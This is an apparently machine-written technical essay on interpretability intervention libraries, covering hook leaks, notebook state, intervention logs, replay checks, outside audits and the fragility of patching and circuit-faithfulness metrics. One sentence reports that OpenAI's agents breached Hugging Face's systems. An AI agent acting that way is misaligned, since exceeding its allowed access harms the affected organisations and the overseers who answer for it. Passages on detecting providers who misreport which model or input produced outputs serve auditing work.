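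The experiments also don't measure the difficulties of functional code. Another commenter on Wadler's post, Matthias, expected one could find a dozen papers on how hard people find recursion and higher-order functions (functions that take or return other functions). Wadler agreed that a study like this does little to settle the dispute between functional and imperative programming. A Penzai edit such as `pz.select(model).at(lambda m: m.sublayers[0])` passes one function to another, so a reader may find it harder than a hook.

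### Stopping accidental changes

Besides making reading mistakes, programmers can change data by accident, and immutable data structures can prevent some of these changes. Michael Coblenz and colleagues tested this with Glacier, an extension to Java, in a study published in 2017. *PLIERS* (Coblenz, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2019) describes the study in detail.

Java's `final` keyword prevents programmers from assigning a new value to a name, but it doesn't protect the contents of what the name refers to. For example, a programmer can declare `final int a[] = {0}` and then write `a[0] = 42` without an error. With Glacier, if a programmer marks a class as immutable, the compiler rejects any code that changes its objects after their creation and requires every object they contain to be immutable too.

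The researchers randomly assigned 20 Java programmers to use `final` or Glacier. Each person first had to make two classes immutable, then modify two small programs whose classes were meant to stay immutable.

| Task | Correct with `final` | Correct with Glacier |
|---|---|---|
| Make `Person` immutable | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Make `Accounts` immutable | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Modify `FileRequest.execute()` | 4 of the 8 who finished | 7 of the 7 who finished |
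| Modify `HashBucket.put()` | 3 of the 10 who finished | 7 of the 7 who finished |

The first two differences are far too large to be chance. The last two need more care. Coblenz and colleagues report p ≈ .007 for the `FileRequest` task, but the same test on the counts above gives about 0.077, so the published figure is probably missing a digit. Their other three p-values match their counts. The table also leaves out people who ran out of time. Counting all 20 attempts in each group, Glacier users completed 14 modifications correctly and `final` users completed 7, which still favours Glacier, but by less than the perfect scores suggest.

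The original paper's abstract, as listed by the research archive CPS-VO, reports a stronger result, that all participants who used `final` made incorrect changes to immutable state. In *Squashing Bugs and Empowering Programmers with User-Centered Programming Language Design*, Coblenz counts such changes in 11 of the 18 tasks that these participants said they had finished. Both can be true if nearly every participant made the mistake in only one task.

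Instructions alone didn't prevent the errors. The `final` group had a three-page tutorial and a page from a well-known textbook on how to enforce immutability safely, but failed every attempt in the first part. In the second part, they often missed that a class was meant to be immutable, although they had just spent time on immutability. Coblenz and colleagues conclude that training may have little effect unless the tools change too. This is a reason to doubt that telling researchers to call `reset_hooks` liberally, as the TransformerLens developers do, will prevent most leaks.

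JAX arrays offer the same kind of protection as Glacier. Penzai's models offer less, because training one model can still change parameters it shares with another, a gap similar to the one in `final`. The Glacier result supports Penzai's advice to freeze parameters, but freezing only helps if researchers remember to do it.

Stricter rules can also make programming harder. An earlier prototype of Glacier let programmers decide object by object what was immutable, and participants had great difficulty managing the complexity. In another experiment by Coblenz and colleagues, with 333 participants in a programming languages course, Rust's restrictions slowed people down. Rust normally allows only one reference through which a program can change a given value. Participants who used Bronze, a garbage collector that relaxes this rule, needed a third of the time on one task and were more likely to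 complete it. JAX doesn't have this rule, since any number of names can refer to an immutable array, so the size of the slowdown won't carry over. But a study of intervention interfaces that counted only errors could miss a disadvantage of the safer design.

Evidence from existing code adds little because it concerns cohesion and complexity rather than error rates. *The Impact of Mutability on Cyclomatic Complexity in Java* (2024) cites a study that found immutable classes more cohesive, but reports no known earlier work relating mutability to a class's complexity.

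### Counting bug fixes by language

Ray and colleagues studied 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages to see whether those in functional languages had fewer bug fixes, as they might if functional programming prevents mistakes. They identified bug fixes by searching the descriptions of 1.5 million commits (saved changes to the code) for words such as "bug" and "fix", then adjusted for each project's age, size, number of commits and number of developers. They reported that 11 languages were associated with more or fewer bug fixes than average, and that projects in functional languages had slightly fewer.

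Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, found serious problems when they reanalysed the data. The search for bug fixes had matched parts of words, so a commit about "infix operators" counted as a bug fix. Translation files ending in `.ts` had also been counted as TypeScript code, though the first of them dated from years before TypeScript existed. Ten independent developers checked a sample of 400 commits, and their answers implied that 36% of the supposed bug fixes weren't bug fixes and that the search had missed some real ones.

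After corrections to the data and the statistics, only four of the 11 associations remained, and the effects were smaller. In the original model, C++ had about 26% more bug-fixing commits than average and Haskell, a functional language, had about 21% fewer. In the reanalysis that allowed for mislabelled commits, the differences shrank to about 17% more and 11% fewer. The model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for individual projects overlapped heavily, even between C++ and Clojure, the languages at the two extremes.

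In *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied that they had reported only a weak association and had warned that other causes might explain it. Berger and colleagues answered with *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019). Ray and colleagues did give that warning, but many readers ignored it. Among citations that discussed the results, Berger and colleagues counted 26 that described a causal effect and four that described only a correlation.

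A count of bug reports for TransformerLens and Penzai would have the same weakness. The two libraries differ in their number of users, the models they support and the experiments people run with them. A popular library might collect more reports because more people look for bugs. The count would also miss the worst errors, which are those nobody notices, such as a leaked hook. The GitHub dispute is therefore a poor basis for predicting which intervention library leads to fewer mistakes.

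### State left behind by earlier code

The closest match to a leaked hook in ordinary software is an order-dependent test. A test is flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code, and order-dependent if its result depends on which other tests ran first.

Suppose a baseline test checks that the toy model returns 3 at x = 2. A steering test attaches a hook that adds 2 to h1, checks that the model returns 7, and doesn't remove the hook. Both pass if they run in that order. In the reverse order, the baseline test gets 7 and fails. Researchers call the baseline test the victim and the steering test the polluter. The opposite case is a brittle test, which passes only if an earlier test has set something up. A notebook experiment is brittle in this way if it works only because an earlier cell attached its hook.

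Gruber, Lukasczyk and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python*, ran 876,186 tests from 22,352 Python projects, 200 times in the same order and 200 times in random order. They found 7,571 flaky tests, 59% of which were order-dependent. Running the order-dependent tests on their own showed that 3,168 were victims and 738 were brittle, while 555 couldn't be analysed. Victims, which fail because an earlier test left state behind, were about four times as common as brittle tests, which fail unless an earlier test sets up state they need.

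Order-dependent tests made up 59% of flaky tests but only about 0.5% of all tests, and finding them required deliberately shuffling the test order. Most projects were small, with a median of three tests. Of the 259 projects labelled as artificial intelligence, 6.6% had at least one flaky test, compared with 4.5% of all projects, but that 6.6% is only 17 projects.

Shared state also causes flaky tests in other languages. *Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2025) cites an earlier study of Java in which 50.5% of flaky tests were order-dependent. The paper also describes tools that repair such tests automatically. One of them, iFixFlakies, looks for "cleaners", tests that happen to reset the polluted state, and reuses their code in a patch. In the toy example, a test that calls `handle.remove()` would be a cleaner.

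We can't infer from these figures how many experiments contain leaked hooks. A test includes the correct answer, so it fails when a polluted baseline gives 7 instead of the expected 3. Researchers don't know the correct result of an experiment in advance, so someone who sees an effect of 10 where the true effect is 6 has no particular reason to doubt it. Researchers also run notebook cells by hand in whatever order suits them, which gives leftover state more chances to interfere than it has in a test suite with a fixed order.

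Macke, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Lineage for Safer Notebook Interactions*, built NBSafety, a tool that tracks dependencies between variables in notebooks. It marks a variable as stale if something it depends on has changed since the variable was last computed. They replayed 666 real notebook sessions from GitHub, and in 117 of them (18%) the user had run a cell that used a stale variable.

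In one session, someone renamed a variable from `w` to `W` but left the old name in the cell that drew the plot. The old `w` was still in memory, so the cell ran without an error and drew the same figure as before. The person reran the cells around 20 times before finding the mistake. In a new session, `w` would not have existed and the cell would have failed at once.

The 18% is probably not a good estimate for notebooks in general. The researchers left out sessions with fewer than 50 cell executions, and variables have more chances to go stale in a long session. They also left out sessions in which most cells raised errors. A stale variable isn't always a mistake, because people sometimes keep an old result on purpose to compare it with a new one, as an interpretability researcher does with a saved baseline. Users seemed to be aware of much of this state, since they were less than a third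 as likely to rerun a cell with stale variables as to rerun a randomly chosen cell.

A functional interface doesn't remove this kind of error and can even introduce it. Suppose a researcher sets `v = 2`, builds `steered` as a copy of the toy model that adds `v` to h1, and gets 7 at x = 2. The researcher then changes `v` to 4 and reruns the last cell without rebuilding the copy. The output is still 7, whereas a hook that looks up `v` each time it runs would give the correct output, 11.

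NBSafety would probably detect the stale copy more easily than a leaked hook. The line that builds `steered` is an assignment, so the tool can record that `steered` depends on `v`. But registering a hook changes the model without assigning anything to the name `model`. The tracking rules that Macke and colleagues list cover assignments, loops and definitions, and it isn't clear whether the tool would detect a hook.

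### AI agents as library users

Coding agents now use these libraries too, but no published study appears to compare their error rates with stateful and functional intervention interfaces. Testing agents on one library would give an error rate, but showing whether the interface design was responsible would require testing the same agents on the same tasks with a second interface.

The experiments on people may not predict how well agents handle side effects. Students had to work out in their heads what `V1++` does, while an agent with access to Python can run the line and see the result. But running the code only helps if the mistake has a visible effect. An agent that revises its code until the errors stop will fix a tensor of the wrong shape, but a leaked hook or steering the wrong layer raises no error.

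The way an agent works may also matter more than the library. Hooks from a previous attempt persist if the agent works in a live notebook, but not if it writes a complete script and runs it in a new process each time. Agents have probably also seen many more examples of PyTorch hooks than of Penzai selectors during training, so they could do better with hooks for reasons unrelated to state. And they may follow documentation literally, which is a problem when the documentation contradicts itself, as nnsight's guide for coding assistants does on tuple outputs.

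### An experiment that would compare the interfaces

Comparing TransformerLens with Penzai would mix the effect of state with the effects of naming, documentation and programming framework. A better experiment would give the same PyTorch model several interfaces, with the same site names and equally long tutorials. Coblenz and colleagues used a similar approach when they tested ideas for a new language inside Java, which their participants already knew.

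Three versions would be enough to start with:

| Interface | How a participant steers h1 | When the edit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | `model.attach("h1", add_two)`, then `model(x)` | when the participant removes it |
| Scoped | `with model.edit("h1", add_two):` around `model(x)` | at the end of the block |
| Functional | `model(x, edits={"h1": add_two})` | when the call returns |

The scoped version is important because it may provide most of the benefit by itself. Without it in the comparison, a good result for the functional interface wouldn't show whether researchers need that interface or could just use `with` blocks more often.

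Participants would be people who already use PyTorch, each randomly assigned to one interface. A crossover design would need fewer people, but someone who had just spent an hour removing hooks by hand might behave differently with the next interface.

Each session should be long enough for leftover state to matter. A participant might measure a baseline, ablate one site, correct a deliberately faulty steering function, recover from an out-of-memory error, and then measure the baseline again. Some tasks should also invite mistakes that a functional interface doesn't prevent, such as choosing the wrong layer or forgetting to update a steering vector. Otherwise the choice of tasks would decide the result. Coblenz and colleagues warn that it isn't hard to design a study in which at least some people make the error the researchers are looking for.

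The software would keep a record, hidden from participants, of every activation it actually changed, and the researchers would use that record to compute the true effect. The main outcome would be the share of reported effects that are wrong without the participant noticing, such as a reported effect of 10 when the true value is 6. If the program stops with an error and the participant fixes it, the participant only loses time, which the researchers would record separately along with unfinished tasks.

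The number of participants depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who report at least one wrong effect with two interfaces, and p̄ is their average, then each group needs roughly

n = (1.96·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 62 people per group if the shares are 30% and 10%, and about 290 per group if they are 30% and 20%. The Glacier study had 10 people per group, which was enough only because the difference was very large.

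Groups of 290 interpretability researchers would be very hard to recruit, but coding agents could do the same tasks hundreds of times. Repeated runs of one model would measure that model's error rate quite precisely but provide much less evidence about other models, so the experiment should include several. It should also compare agents that start a new process for every script with agents that keep a notebook open.

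A second group would then read the finished code. For a marked call such as `model(x)`, they would state which edits were active and predict whether the output matched the baseline. This task resembles the one Dolado and colleagues gave their students, except that here the relevant line could be anywhere in the notebook. It would measure how well an outsider can check an experiment. That could differ between the three interfaces even if the original researchers made equally few mistakes with each.

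## Recording and checking what was actually changed

The experiment proposed above relies on a log of every activation that an edit changed. Researchers can also keep such a log in ordinary work, with any interface. A hook, a Penzai layer and an nnsight block all receive a tensor and pass one on, so code in any of them can record the tensor's shape, the size of the change and the tokens affected.

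An intervention record based on a run log contains both what the researcher requested and what the program measured while the model ran. The measurements must come from the run itself, because otherwise a hook with a missing return line would be recorded as a working edit.

### A sample record

Suppose a researcher steers GPT-2 towards love and away from hate while it generates ten tokens after the prompt "I think dogs are". The experiment is invented, and the hashes are shortened.

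| Field | Requested | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `gpt2`, 32-bit, no processing | hash `41c7…`, same before and after |
| Vector v | `love_minus_hate.pt` | hash `b09e…`, 768 numbers, length 1 |
| Input | "I think dogs are" | 4 tokens, no padding or start marker |
| Site | output of layer 6, counting from 0 | `transformer.h.6`, a plain tensor |
| Shape | batch × tokens × 768 | 1 × 4 × 768 in step 0, then 1 × 1 × 768 |
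| Positions and steps | every position, steps 0 to 9 | edit ran 10 times, on 13 tokens |
| Edit | h + 8v | change of length 8 along v at all 13 tokens |
| Order | no other edits | no other hooks on the model |
| Key-value cache | on, empty at the start | 13 tokens stored at the end |
| Decoding | greedy, 10 new tokens | the ten token IDs |
| Versions | as installed | transformers 5.22.0; also PyTorch, CUDA, GPU model and code commit |
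| Baseline | before and after | same logits both times |

The edit affects 13 tokens because the model processes the four prompt tokens in step 0 and one new token in each of the nine later steps. It never processes the tenth new token. With the cache off, the edit would still run ten times, but on 4 + 5 + … + 13 = 85 tokens.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 64 characters, and changing a single number in a file changes the hash completely. Vitenko stores the SHA-256 of the VERS steering vector in the files that fix each experiment's settings, so a different vector saved under the same name would not match the stored hash.

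Hashing the weights in memory just before the run captures changes made after loading, when a library may fold layer normalisation into the weights or convert them to a lower precision. A hash of the weights file misses these changes. Hashing the weights again after the run detects a bias that was edited for steering and not restored.

Researchers should keep the vector itself as well as its hash, because a hash shows only whether two vectors are identical, not how close they are. Vitenko built the VERS vector by editing text explanations of activations at 35 tokens, turning both versions of each text back into activations, and averaging the differences. Rebuilding the vector from the saved differences gave an identical copy. The saved data did not include the explanations, so a rebuild from the beginning had to generate new ones. The new vector had a cosine similarity of 0.996 to the original,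 which for vectors of length 1 means a difference of length about 0.09.

Researchers should keep the exact text used to make a vector, because rewording it can change the vector. Five paraphrases of Vitenko's template gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754.

Library versions belong in the record because the same weights can give different activations under different versions. In the forum thread *Inconsistent GPT2Model results between transformers versions*, a user ran one small GPT-2 model on the same padded input under transformers 4.50.0 and 4.52.3. The outputs shown for the real tokens agreed to about four decimal places, but those for the padding differed; the first number changed from −0.3115 to −0.0724. The user's classifier gave different scores as a result, although a hash of the weights would have been the same under both versions.

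### What each interface can fill in

Any Python program can hash the weights and the vector, save the token IDs, and list the installed versions and the decoding and cache settings. The fields that describe the edit depend more on the interface:

| Interface | What it can fill in automatically | What the researcher has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hooks | tensor shape, number of calls, order of hooks on a module | formula, strength, intended positions |
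| TransformerLens | the same, plus the hook point's name | formula, strength, intended positions |
| pyvene | layer, component, kind of edit | positions, dimensions and values passed in the call |
| nnsight, graph versions | module, every operation and its constants | where the vector came from |
| Penzai | structure of the edited model, so site and order | full arrays, code of custom layers |
| vLLM-Lens | vector, layers, strength, positions | where the vector came from, cache history |

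Cooney's *vLLM-lens* describes a vLLM plug-in from the UK government's repository. Each request carries its own steering vector, along with the layers, scale, positions and a norm-matching setting, so saving the request records most of what was requested. The package files also come with a SHA-256 hash and a signed statement that links them to one commit of the source code, so a version number is enough to find the exact code.

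None of these interfaces completes the measured half of the record by default, so researchers need to add a few lines of logging and some checks that the log is reliable.

### Six checks around a run

The quickest check is to list the hooks on each module in `model.modules()` before the first baseline and after the last run. In the toy model, a leftover `add_two` would appear under `layer1`. The list should name the hooks, not just count them, because recent versions of `transformers` add permanent hooks of their own. This check misses PyTorch's program-wide hooks, replaced `forward` methods, changed weights, and edits built into compiled code.

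Next, the researcher runs an intervention that should change nothing and compares the output with the baseline. Adding 0·v is the simplest choice. If the output changes, the intervention code has a side effect, such as converting the activation to a lower precision. But adding zero changes nothing at any site, so this test can't detect an intervention at the wrong site.

Copying an activation onto itself is a stronger version of this test. Suppose the code reads h1 but writes to h2 by mistake. At x = 2, this puts 3 where 6 should be, and the output is 0 instead of 3. If the code both reads and writes h2 when it should use h1, the output is still 3 and the mistake goes unnoticed. A hook left active from an earlier run also goes unnoticed, because it affects the baseline and the test run equally.

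The third check is to read the edited tensor back at the input of the next module, not inside the edit. If a hook computes `output = output + 2` on a value of 3 but doesn't return the result, a log inside the hook will record 5, as if the edit had succeeded, while `layer2` still receives 3.

Comparing the actual change with the intended one at every prompt and position catches rounding errors and edits that reach only the first prompt in a batch. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 20 are spaced 0.125 apart, so adding 0.05 to 20 leaves it at 20. This comparison doesn't show whether the edit was made at the intended site. When several GPUs share a layer, it may also check only one copy of the activations. For example, vLLM-Lens steers on all the GPUs but captures activations only from the first.

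A counter inside the edit records how often it ran and on which tokens. For the sample record, the correct counts are 10 runs and 13 tokens. A second copy of the hook with the same counter would double both. An edit limited to the prompt would give 1 run and 4 tokens, and a compiled model that ignores the hook would give 0 for both. Saving the text of each edited token makes off-by-one errors easier to spot, because "dogs" in place of "are" is more noticeable than a 2 in place of a 3. The counts can be correct even if the edit used the wrong layer or strength.

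Repeating the baseline after the experiment catches anything the experiment left behind, including hooks, changed weights and a reused key-value cache. If the toy model gives 3 before the experiment and 7 after it, some change is still in effect. If a hook leaked before the first baseline, both baselines give 7 and the check passes. A third baseline in a new process would catch that leak.

Repeated baselines are hard to compare if the model samples its answers. Vitenko twice ran the unmodified 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same 400 questions, sampling four answers to each, and got accuracies of 90.2% and 91.4%. A leak that lowered accuracy by one percentage point would be indistinguishable from this sampling noise, so it is better to compare logits on a fixed input.

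Even repeated clean baseline runs may not match exactly. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions affects the result, and that order can depend on what else is in the batch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and produced 80 different texts. The researcher can run several clean baselines to see how much variation to expect.

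The sixth check is to run the same intervention through two backends. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is a library that finds which learned features inside a model cause an output and how they connect. It originally ran on TransformerLens. According to Decode Research's release notes, version 0.3.0 added nnsight as a second backend in January 2026, along with tests that the two give identical results. Such tests can catch a misleading alias or unexpected weight processing, because the two backends are unlikely to share either fault.

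Comparing two backends can't catch a mistake that both share. Version 0.3.1 of *circuit-tracer* fixed two errors in the "error nodes", which stand for whatever the learned features fail to explain. The first error inflated these nodes for certain Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 graphs. The release notes don't limit it to one backend, so both may well have produced the same wrong values. The second error affected Gemma 3 instruct models, where the library zeroed the nodes only at position 0 instead of at the first four positions. There was no second backend to compare, since Gemma 3 requires nnsight, according to the package page. Counting the zeroed positions would have revealed the error, because the count would have been 1 instead of 4.

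Using two backends can also cause errors. The announcement of *vLLM-Lens* describes a common workflow in which researchers generate text with vLLM, then switch to Hugging Face's transformers to study the activations. Those activations come from a separate computation from the one that produced the text, so the record should include the backend used for each.

### Replaying a saved run

Vitenko used site audits and replays to confirm that VERS steered at the intended tokens. VERS picks these tokens using its line-break rule, so anyone with the saved text can work out where the edit should have run and compare that with the log.

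In a replay, the model processes a saved answer instead of writing a new one. Vitenko replayed 789 steered answers, about 1.93 million tokens, once with the hook active at its original places and once without it, and compared each token's probability in the two replays. For the tokens right after a steered paragraph break, about 1% of the total, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. For all other tokens the median was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2.

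A hook that never fired would have given ratios of 1 everywhere, and one that steered every token would probably have moved far more of the ratios away from 1. The replay also shows that steered entries in the key-value cache had little effect on later tokens in this experiment. Because the replay keeps the text fixed, it doesn't measure how steering affects later tokens by changing the words the model continues from.

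The saved text can itself be evidence of steering. If the ratio of 793 means that the tokens were more likely with the hook, as seems natural, an unsteered model would rarely have written them. Karvonen and colleagues developed this kind of test for checking whether a company ran the model it advertises. The company and the verifier share a random seed, and the verifier recomputes the score of each possible token i:

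z_i = logit_i + T·g_i

Here T is the sampling temperature and g_i is random noise fixed by the seed. The verifier picks the token with the highest z. If the company reported a different token, the gap between the two tokens' z scores measures the disagreement. In honest runs, over 98% of tokens match exactly. The verifier sets the threshold from runs on trusted hardware.

With this method, Karvonen and colleagues almost perfectly distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens. When the company also sent compressed activations, two tokens were enough. They tested rounding, sampling errors and simulated bugs, but not steering. An unreported steering vector should be detectable in the same way if it changes the logits by more than rounding does. The compressed activations show only that the text and the activations fit together. A dishonest company could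 still generate the text some other way and compute matching activations afterwards.

### What an outside auditor can verify

An auditor who has only a paper's text can check whether its description of the intervention is complete and consistent. For example, the auditor can notice that the paper describes a steering site in two different ways, but can't tell which description the code follows.

An auditor who also has the code can compare it with the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real discrepancies between 72 papers and their code. In 55% of them, the code does something different from what the paper describes. In the rest, a step is missing from either the paper or the code. In one discrepancy, the method described in the paper multiplies a layer's activations by one vector and adds another, but the code first squeezes both vectors into the range from 0 to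 1, so someone who reimplemented the method from the paper would make a different edit.

These discrepancies are hard to find. The best of the 22 AI models tested found 46.7% of them, and the models had particular trouble with details that the paper omits. Newer models may find more, but the code alone doesn't show the order in which someone ran the notebook cells or what the vector file contained. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, so their dataset wouldn't include a leaked hook.

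A stored intervention, such as a configuration file or graph, lets the auditor check more without running the model. They can confirm that the site exists, that the vector has the right number of dimensions and that its hash matches, but they still have to rely on the researcher's report of the effect.

An auditor can test the effect by rerunning the experiment on the same weights. Running the original code repeats any mistake in it, such as a wrong layer number. Rewriting the edit from the record is a better test, and the original code can then help explain any difference. Replication also requires continued access to the model even after newer versions replace it, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

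Anyone can attempt such a rerun on an open-weight model, but on a proprietary model the company must allow it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) suggests giving outside researchers only the access their work requires, through controlled interfaces. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed the intervention graph partly to provide this kind of access.

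The usual categories of model access don't make clear whether an auditor can repeat an intervention. Charnock and colleagues define grey-box access as limited access to internals such as hidden activations, and white-box access as full access, including gradients and fine-tuning. White-box access presumably includes changing activations, but grey-box access could mean only reading them. Auditors who want to repeat a steering experiment should therefore ask explicitly for write access to activations.

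Outside researchers also need the original code and records, which are separate from access to the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes source code and internal evaluation results as "outside-the-box" access, and describes both this and access to model internals as currently highly limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate and could not query the main model involved. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that access still has no shared operational definition.

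A company could let auditors submit edits in a format like vLLM-Lens's and return the measured half of the record without releasing its weights. The auditor would then have to trust those measurements. Goyal and colleagues studied a related problem, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained detectors on 1,500 small classifiers and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors that saw only the classifier's prediction stayed at about 0.5, however much data they had. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, its last hidden layer 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05.

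These classifiers had only five inputs, so the numbers won't carry over to language models. But the results suggest that an auditor should ask for activations from several layers, not only the edited one, because a false report would then have to be consistent across all of them.

### Reuse on another model

A record that fully specifies an experiment on one model doesn't specify the same experiment on another. The first problem is finding the equivalent site. If circuit-tracer's nnsight backend doesn't cover a model yet, someone has to map each standard name to the corresponding part of that model. Load-time tests like nnterp's can check the shapes but not whether two layers play the same role.

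The intervention site can change even when the model stays the same. Vitenko rebuilt SEAL, a published steering method, for comparison and edited the output of block 20, one block later than the original code does. Vitenko reports the difference, so a reader can choose either version.

To move the VERS vector from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to larger ones, Vitenko kept the relative depth roughly constant. Layer 20 of 28 became layer 26 of 36, 34 of 48 and 67 of 94. The vector couldn't simply be copied, because each model represents information in its own coordinates. Vitenko ran the same text through both models, recorded about 46,700 pairs of activations, and fitted a linear map W from the small model to the large one. The new direction is

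N_target = W·N / ‖W·N‖

Pairing the activations was easy because all Qwen3 models share a tokenizer. With different tokenizers, the researcher would first have to decide which tokens correspond. They would also have to check the rule for where to steer, since it depends on tokens that contain line breaks and on the markers around the model's reasoning.

Vitenko also had to tune the strength separately for each model, using 1 for the original, 0.75 for the next two and 1.5 for the largest, which has 235 billion parameters. At a strength of 2, the largest model hit its length limit in 39% of its answers. With the tuned strengths, the mapped direction shortened the larger models' output by 30% to 35% on a set of maths questions.

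A shorter output could come from the map rather than the direction, so Vitenko also sent random directions through the same maps. These made the output 3.5% to 7.2% longer. Anyone who reuses an intervention on a new model needs a control like this and a record that includes the map, the data used to fit it and the new strength.

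## What unstated intervention details do to safety-relevant findings

Omitting a detail from an intervention record is harmful only if the detail could have changed the conclusion. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for patching and ablation, by repeating well-known experiments on small models and varying one choice at a time.

### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Locating a behavior within a model by patching usually takes three runs. The model processes a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", then a corrupted version, then the corrupted version again with one activation copied from the clean run. If the copy restores the answer "Paris", that activation carried information needed for the answer. Researchers corrupt the prompt either by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens or by swapping in a similar subject, such as "The Colosseum".

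Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with swapping in a different subject, using 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL. An influential 2022 study had used noise and concluded that the model recalls facts mainly in its early and middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped subjects. Across their settings, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They don't call the noise result an illusion, and swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

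"Around layer 16" also doesn't specify how many layers were restored at once. Like the earlier study, Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent layers together. When they corrupted the input with noise and used probability as the metric, this gave a peak 1.75 times as high as restoring the five layers one at a time and adding up the effects.

The measure of success matters too. One option is the probability of "Paris", and another is the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

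| Corruption | Ratio, using probability | Ratio, using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token seems to matter more than the middle ones in three of the four cases, and less in the fourth.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. They looked for signs of this in indirect object identification (IOI), a task where the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the right name give it 0.58 of their attention. After a swap, these heads work as usual, with the names' roles exchanged. Under noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the heads that direct them recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery)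 but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

Measuring effects by probability can also hide a component that makes the model worse. In GPT-2 small, head 11.10 pushes the model away from the right name. After a swap, the right name has a probability of only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant below 0.003 − 2·0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, so they missed it when they used probability. They did detect it with the logit difference.

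A phrase like "we patched head 5" also doesn't specify the direction of the copy. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that copying clean values into a corrupted run and copying corrupted values into a clean run are not symmetric. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one head in a clean run changes nothing because the other still works, so the head looks unimportant. But restoring the same head in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so the head looks sufficient.

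### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

A circuit is the part of a network that, according to the researchers who propose it, does most of the work on a task. Its faithfulness is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

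- how finely the researchers divide the model
- whether they ablate whole components or single connections between them
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether they destroy a clean signal or restore one in a corrupted run
- whether they edit the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The published score for the IOI circuit was 87%, meaning the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score. Using resample instead of mean ablation lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific token positions, had a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured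 the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the order of two arithmetic steps can change a circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives (2 + 2)/(4 + 1) = 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. The original IOI study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

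A commenter on the forum version of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* pointed out that mean ablation also involves choosing which dataset to average over. Averaging over IOI prompts keeps the information those prompts share, such as that a name comes next, while averaging over web text would remove much of that information too.

Miller and colleagues show that the choice of ablation can change which circuit counts as correct. They use a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program, not trained. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters. Resample ablation replaces what the connection carries with values from another input, but the positions are the same there, so nothing changes and the connection is left out of the circuit. Zero ablation erases the positions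 and breaks the model, so the connection is included. A 2023 study treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer but tested three search algorithms using resample ablation, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues matched the ablations, and adapted two of the algorithms to score connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for inputs on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both failed on harmless inputs from their own tasks.

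### What later studies added

The word "faithfulness" still covers different experiments. Two papers from 2026 use nearly the same formula:

faithfulness = (circuit − fully ablated) / (full model − fully ablated)

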